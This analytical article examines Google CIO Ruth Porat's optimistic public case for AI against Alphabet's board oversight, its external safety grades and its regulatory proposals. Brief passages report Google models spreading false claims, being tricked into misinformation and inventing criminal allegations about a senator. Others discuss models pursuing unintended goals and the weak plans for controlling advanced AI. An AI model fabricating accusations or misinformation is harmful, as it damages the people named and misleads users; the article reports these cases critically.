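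The nine-to-one ratio does not show how many jobs there would be. At that ratio, a data center that employs 100 people would support 1,000 jobs in all, which could transform a small town but would barely affect a national labor market. The ratio also does not resolve the worry about displacement, since an office worker whose job AI takes over may live far from any data center and may not want to become an electrician.

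Porat argued that data centers slowed the rise in electricity prices through 2024 by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more customers. This does happen where a grid has spare capacity, but where a utility has to build new power plants and lines, those costs can push bills up. Porat herself says the United States has invested too little in its grid for decades. According to *Google CIO Ruth Porat on AI Optimism, Data Centers* (2026), she expected data centers to grow from 4% of the grid to 12%, so prices before 2025 are a poor guide to future prices.

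Google's commitments are therefore better evidence than the price history. In Davos, Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, warned that people would turn against AI if it doubled their electricity bills. Porat answered that Google pays utilities in advance for new infrastructure so that other customers do not have to, and runs a fund that helps weatherize homes. In 2026 she also signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, which commits Google to cover any increase in energy prices rather than pass it on to consumers. Outsiders can check this protection more easily than the others she describes, because households can see their bills.

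### The $4 trillion estimate

Porat often says AI could add $4 trillion to US economic output. She does not name the source in any published account of these appearances, and she describes the number differently from one appearance to the next.

| Occasion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Krach Institute, October 2024 | "Trillions of GDP growth" |
| Stanford, 2025 | $4 trillion a year for the US by 2030, from "one estimate" |
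| ASCO, May 2025 | About $20 trillion for the world by 2030, from "economists" |
| Global Forum, September 2025 | $4 trillion by 2030, no country named |
| Riyadh, October 2025 | $200 billion for Saudi Arabia, trillions globally |
| Davos, January 2026 | $4 trillion for the US, more than €1 trillion for Europe, no date |
| New York, June 2026 | About $4 trillion for the US "over the next several years" |

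Porat did not say whether the $4 trillion was an annual gain or a total over five years. In New York, Krishna treated it as an annual gain and compared it with a future US economy of $40 trillion, which makes it 10% of output. To reach that in five years, the economy would have to grow about two percentage points faster every year. If the $4 trillion is instead a five-year total, it averages $800 billion a year, or 2% of the same economy.

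The estimate describes what AI could add if organizations adopt it widely and well. In September 2025 Porat said the gain would come "with proper application across industry and the public sector", and that this was happening slowly.

Porat offered some early evidence in New York, where she said that 80% of the small businesses applying AI were seeing higher revenue and profit. But a business can gain revenue by taking customers from a competitor, which does not raise total output. Her own example of the steam engine suggests that the gains from a general-purpose technology can arrive long after its invention, which is a reason to doubt that AI's gains will arrive as early as 2030.

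### The risks she names

Porat has named a fairly wide range of risks to her various audiences.

| Risk | Where she raised it | Response she described |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Global Forum, Davos 2026, governors | Training in AI and skilled trades |
| Scarce or expensive electricity | Stanford, Davos 2026, governors, New York | A modernized grid; Google pays for new capacity |
| Harm to children | Davos 2026 | Regulation, not specified |
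| False or deceptive information | Global Forum, *Fast Company* | Testing and SynthID |
| Unequal access | Global Forum, Davos 2026 | Services on phones, undersea cables, training |
| Cyberattacks and data breaches | ASCO, *Fast Company* | Security by design, AI defenses, CodeMender |
| Losing ground to China | Davos 2025 and 2026, Stanford | Investment abroad, fewer barriers to exports |
| Companies falling behind | Stanford, *Fast Company* | Early adoption and investment |
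| Public anxiety | Davos 2026, *Fast Company* | Benefits that people can see in their own lives |

She takes the last of these very seriously. According to a profile published with the Krach Institute transcript, she said at the *Fast Company* event in May 2026 that the greatest AI-related threat to national security was "anxiety in America about AI more than anything else". Anxiety can slow adoption, but it can also be a sensible response to the other risks in the table.

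Porat discusses two kinds of misuse, criminals attacking hospitals and images that pass for photographs, and she presents AI mainly as a defense against both. She does not mention people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or humans losing control of AI. She told the oncologists that AI agents act "on your behalf and under your control", which assumes that the problem of control is solved. She also does not mention a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear. She came closest in October 2026, when she called for governance of "financial risk, the model risk, the build-out risk". In banking, where she made her career, "model risk" usually means losses caused by relying on a faulty model.

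Google's June 2026 paper divides AI policy into two parts, and Porat's public remarks cover most of the first but almost none of the second. The first part covers widely used products and deals with jobs, children, energy and reliable information, much like Porat's list. The second covers the most advanced models, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these models, Google proposes an independent regulator, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, confirm before each major release that they had followed them, and undergo annual audits.

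The paper also calls for an approach "both bold and responsible" and links to the AI Principles. Porat does not appear to have cited the Principles in any published speech or interview. The paper describes missing out on AI's benefits as "the greatest risk of all", which is close to her remark to *Fast Company* that missing the shift to AI was the one error Google could not make.

Her job explains some of the omissions, since governors and ministers naturally ask her about power lines and employment. But she also meets heads of state, whose governments will have to decide how to supervise the most advanced models. Her published remarks give them little reason to think these models need supervision.

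## How outside observers have judged the approach

Outside observers have judged Alphabet's record on AI far more often than Porat's case for it. Two *Fortune* writers gave short, broadly friendly verdicts on Porat in 2026. Judgments of the company have been mixed. Shareholders twice voted down proposals to make a board committee responsible for AI. A panel of experts gave Google DeepMind a C for safety, the third-best grade among nine companies. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, fully supported three of Google's seven principles for regulation.

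### Verdicts on Porat and the phrase

After hearing Porat at the Economic Club of New York in June 2026, Hinchliffe wrote that she had "painted a pretty rosy picture of AI's impact". Porat accepted a responsibility to protect against the downside, but Hinchliffe objected that she spent most of her time on the good side of things people dislike about AI, such as its effects on energy costs and on the towns that host data centers. Hinchliffe pointed out that consumers still have concerns and mentioned the activist Erin Brockovich's campaign for more openness from companies that build data centers.

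In October, Brady credited Porat with "a pragmatic optimism" and called her "more Main Street than Silicon Valley". Brady cited Porat's remarks on skilled trades, energy and trust, and her warning about downside risk. She also thought Porat's years on Wall Street had helped her bring discipline to a company with sprawling bets on robots and solar-powered drones.

The two verdicts are compatible, since Porat defended data centers in New York and gave a clearer warning at the *Fortune* summit. Neither writer examined whether the safeguards she describes work. *Fortune* ranks Porat 11th on its list of the most powerful women in business, and Brady was reporting from the magazine's own event. The most skeptical comment on Porat herself still comes from Goswami, who saw some political expediency in her warnings about China.

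In April 2023, Meyer responded to Pichai's promise to be both bold and "very responsible". He thought Google had good reason for caution. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had just reported that Bard could easily be tricked into producing misinformation, and Bard's product lead had told employees that such models were poor at keeping to facts. But Meyer wanted Pichai to show that Google's reluctance was not "just down to cost implications or a lack of overarching strategy".

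That challenge applies to Porat too. A month earlier she had told investors that Google tests its products because users trust it, and had agreed that the new models cost more to run. Both are reasons to launch slowly, so observers could not tell from the slow launch alone how much safety had mattered.

### Who on the board is responsible

In 2024 a group of shareholders asked Alphabet's board to put its Audit and Compliance Committee in charge of overseeing AI and ensuring that managers fully implemented the AI Principles. Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund led the group, which included two communities of Benedictine nuns. According to Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement*, they cited press reports that Google was working on AI that gives life advice, and that a version of Bard connected to users' email had behaved erratically. These reports suggest haste, but do not show that the board had failed.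 The shareholders' better point was that outsiders could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between the Principles and Alphabet's "financial goals".

The board answered that all its members already oversaw AI, and that the committee's charter covered the subject under broader headings such as privacy, child safety and human rights. It therefore saw "no incremental benefit" in naming AI. It said the AI Principles "guide our bold and responsible approach to AI", but did not explain how it settles conflicts between them and profit. The proposal won 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI, an international network of investors.

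In October 2025 Alphabet created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. It also removed civil and human rights from the committee charters, according to a later proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. The board had relied on that heading, among others, the year before.

The Canadian investor group SHARE (2026) filed that later proposal with Parnassus Investments and the Danish fund PFA Pension. SHARE asked the board to add AI, including its effects on human rights, to the audit committee's charter. It said that Microsoft, Meta, Cisco and others had already given a board committee this duty. It also pointed to lawsuits, including some over alleged harm to minors that Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI had settled.

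In Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the board replied that the new committee helps oversee AI risks "as needed", and that accountability is clear because the whole board is responsible. Shared responsibility means no director can ignore the subject, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know whom to blame when something goes wrong.

The 2026 proposal won 3.73% of the vote. Insiders held 58.9% of the voting power through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so they could defeat any proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official results, estimates that even without those shares support would have been only 11.5%, assuming that their holders all voted with the board. On the same assumption, a proposal for a report on AI misinformation would have won 28.6%, and one on the use of data in AI 37.6%. Outside investors apparently cared more about information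 on particular risks than about the wording of a charter.

The dispute is relevant to Porat's remark in Davos about the license to pursue AI's benefits, though she is not a director and has made no public claim about the board's committees. Within Alphabet, the board could withdraw that license, but it has declined to give any one committee an explicit duty to consider doing so.

### Promises that did not last

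In 2024, the board cited the old AI Principles in arguing against another proposal, for a report on AI misinformation. It told shareholders that the Principles listed "applications we will not pursue". Google deleted that list about nine months later, before the next annual meeting. In its 2026 answers on AI oversight and misinformation, the board again cited the 2018 Principles as its guide, without mentioning that Google had rewritten them.

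Outsiders have noticed the change most in military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among four companies that dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defense partnerships. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. "Ban" overstates Google's earlier position, because its 2018 Principles ruled out weapons work but allowed other work for armed forces. The institute's reviewers also mentioned "employee dissent over military contracts" at Google DeepMind and complaints of retaliation.

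Google's defense is that democracies should lead in AI and companies should help them protect national security, as Manyika and Hassabis argued in February 2025. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, had made a similar case in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (June 2024). He wrote that the countries that deploy AI best will win the technology race, and he included national security among AI's uses.

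Porat does not appear to have cited the Principles or discussed weapons in public, so she did not break a promise here. But her argument for exporting American AI rests on the same view of competition with China. The episode weakens any assurance that Google will protect against the downside, because the company wrote the protections itself and could remove them without anyone else's consent.

### Google DeepMind's safety grade

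The Summer 2026 edition of the Index, published in July, is the broadest outside assessment of Alphabet's safety work. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six domains. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Domain | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
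| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules for finding and limiting severe risks | C | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | C- | B | C |
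| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy positions | B- | B+ | B- |
| **Overall score (maximum 4.3)** | | **2.01 (C)** | **2.66 (C+)** | **2.28 (C)** |

Google DeepMind came third, about as far ahead of fourth-placed Meta (1.32) as it was behind Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, it had scored 1.76, a C-. Its score has since risen more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although the institute has changed some indicators.

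The Index has limits as a measure of safety. It relies mostly on public evidence, so a careful but secretive company can score badly. The institute also cannot verify what companies say about themselves. Some indicators reward agreement with a policy. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models well.

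The institute's praise for Google's "strong watermark protection" directly supports Porat, who cited the company's watermarking tool, SynthID, as one of her two examples of responsibility in May 2026. The Index does not measure whether a company's AI tools make other people's software safer, so it does not cover her other example, CodeMender.

Most of the reviewers' criticism concerned the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework describes capabilities that could allow severe harm, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, and Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching those capabilities. If a model gets close, the company is supposed to strengthen its security against theft and its safeguards against misuse. The reviewers approved of how the framework matches risks to levels of security. The institute also welcomed newer sections on manipulation, on models that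 pursue goals their developers did not intend, and on the use of models inside the company before release.

They found three main weaknesses:

- **Vague thresholds.** The framework mostly describes its danger levels in words instead of numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would require stronger safeguards. One way to get a number is a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. None of the nine companies had run one on the flagship model that the reviewers assessed.
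- **Unclear authority.** Google DeepMind has a forum that approves releases, but the institute could not tell which body, if any, can stop one independently of the executives. It also found no audit of the framework.
- **A weaker promise to pause.** One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" earlier commitments to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards.

The last weakness is the most relevant to what Porat has said. Hassabis has said he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI, but according to the Future of Life Institute, he and the other leaders who have said this would stop only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but this condition lets the least willing competitor decide how much protection everyone gets. Porat's October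 call to fortify the downside risk "collectively" has the same weakness.

Google has accepted part of this scrutiny by completing the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not. Alphabet said in its 2026 proxy statement that Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model. Even if this is true, it does not answer the criticism, because a company can run many tests without saying in advance what result would stop a release.

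No company scored higher than a C+, so the grade does not show that Google is careless by the standards of its industry. The reviewers thought even the leaders had no credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the results as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

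### Disclosure and accuracy

Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that it continues to "lead the industry in disclosure and accountability", citing its yearly progress reports and its model cards, which describe how each AI model works, what it is for and how it performed in tests. The Index supports a weaker claim, since Anthropic scored higher than Google DeepMind on information sharing. Google DeepMind's B- equals OpenAI's grade and is well above those of the six companies below them. The reviewers found Google's model cards somewhat less detailed than the leaders' reports. Unlike Anthropic, Google also doesn't publish its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) or a full description of how its models should behave.

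The two sides also disagree about outside testing. Alphabet names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as "independent evaluators" of its models. The Future of Life Institute counts external testing in Google's favor but says that payment from the developer limits the testers' independence. Somebody has to fund the work, and payment alone does not make a result wrong, but payment matters more when the developer can also decide what the testers may examine or publish.

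Google's reorganization in August 2026 raised a similar worry about the company's own staff. Blueprint for Free Speech reported fears that moving the AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs would reduce the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats. Walker runs global affairs, which also argues Google's case to governments. The team might gain influence over policy there, but it would be further from the researchers whose models it has to assess.

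Whether Google's products are accurate is a more direct test of Porat, who told *Fast Company* that the company "stands for quality". Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian investor, collected evidence against this in its 2026 proposal on misinformation:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, found that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. But the headline figure for AI models in the same audit was 35%, so Gemini did about twice as well as that.
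- NewsGuard also found that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, produced images supporting false claims every time testers asked for them. A watermark can help people identify such images later, but it does not stop anyone from making them.
- In October 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from a platform for developers, after a US senator said that it had invented serious criminal allegations about her.

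The board replied that language models sometimes make mistakes and that Google tests for them before and after launch. In 2025, one Google team ran more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make the company's AI misbehave. The board saw no need for the outside assessment that Vancity wanted. Porat never said how often an answer may be wrong, so these results do not refute her. They show why the number matters, because an error rate lower than competitors' could still be far too high for her own example of a parent asking about a child's medicine.

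### Google's principles for regulation

Walker offered his seven principles in June 2024 as "the foundation of bold and responsible AI regulation". Two weeks later the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024) called them "something of a mixed bag". Despite its title, the statement is about these proposals for governments, not the AI Principles that govern Google's own work.

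| Google's principle | What Walker proposed | The center's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Support responsible innovation | Spend more on both innovation and safeguards | Supports |
| Focus on outputs | Regulate what AI produces, not how developers build it | Too late for catastrophic risks |
| Balance copyright | Let websites opt out of AI training | Supports, with particular praise for the opt-out |
| Plug gaps in existing laws | Add rules only where current law falls short | Prefers new laws for harms specific to AI, such as sexual deepfakes |
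| Empower existing agencies | "Make every agency an AI agency" | Works for AI in aircraft, but not for general-purpose models |
| Use a hub and spokes | A central body of experts supports the other agencies | Supports only if the hub can regulate |
| Strive for alignment | National rules that follow international standards | Supports |

The main dispute was about timing. Walker argued that rules based on outputs deal with real problems and avoid blocking useful research. In response, the center cited AlphaFold, the protein system that was also Porat's main scientific example when she spoke to oncologists. The center wrote that AlphaFold's outputs are harmless but that the same techniques could help someone design a poison or a virus. It wanted safeguards and outside auditors in place before a developer starts a training run that uses $100 million of computing power.

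Each side is right about a different kind of harm. A regulator can wait for complaints about a chatbot that draws historically inaccurate pictures and then easily correct the problem, but a rule that applies only after the harmful output comes too late if a model has helped someone release a virus.

The center also objected to Walker's choice of the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the hub, because that agency writes voluntary standards and does not want to become a regulator. The center thought dividing oversight of a general-purpose model among 20 agencies would multiply the paperwork and leave none of them with enough expertise.

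Google has since moved toward the center's position. Its June 2026 policy paper proposes an independent regulator for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered evidence up to June 3, described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy" and contrasted this with Hassabis's public statements about risk. They may not have seen the new proposal. How Google acts when legislators write a bill will be better evidence than a proposal.

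Porat's best-known request to regulators is that countries align their rules, which matches the seventh principle, one the center supported. Google and the center disagreed most about whether governments should act before a dangerous model is released, and Porat has not publicly taken a side on that question.
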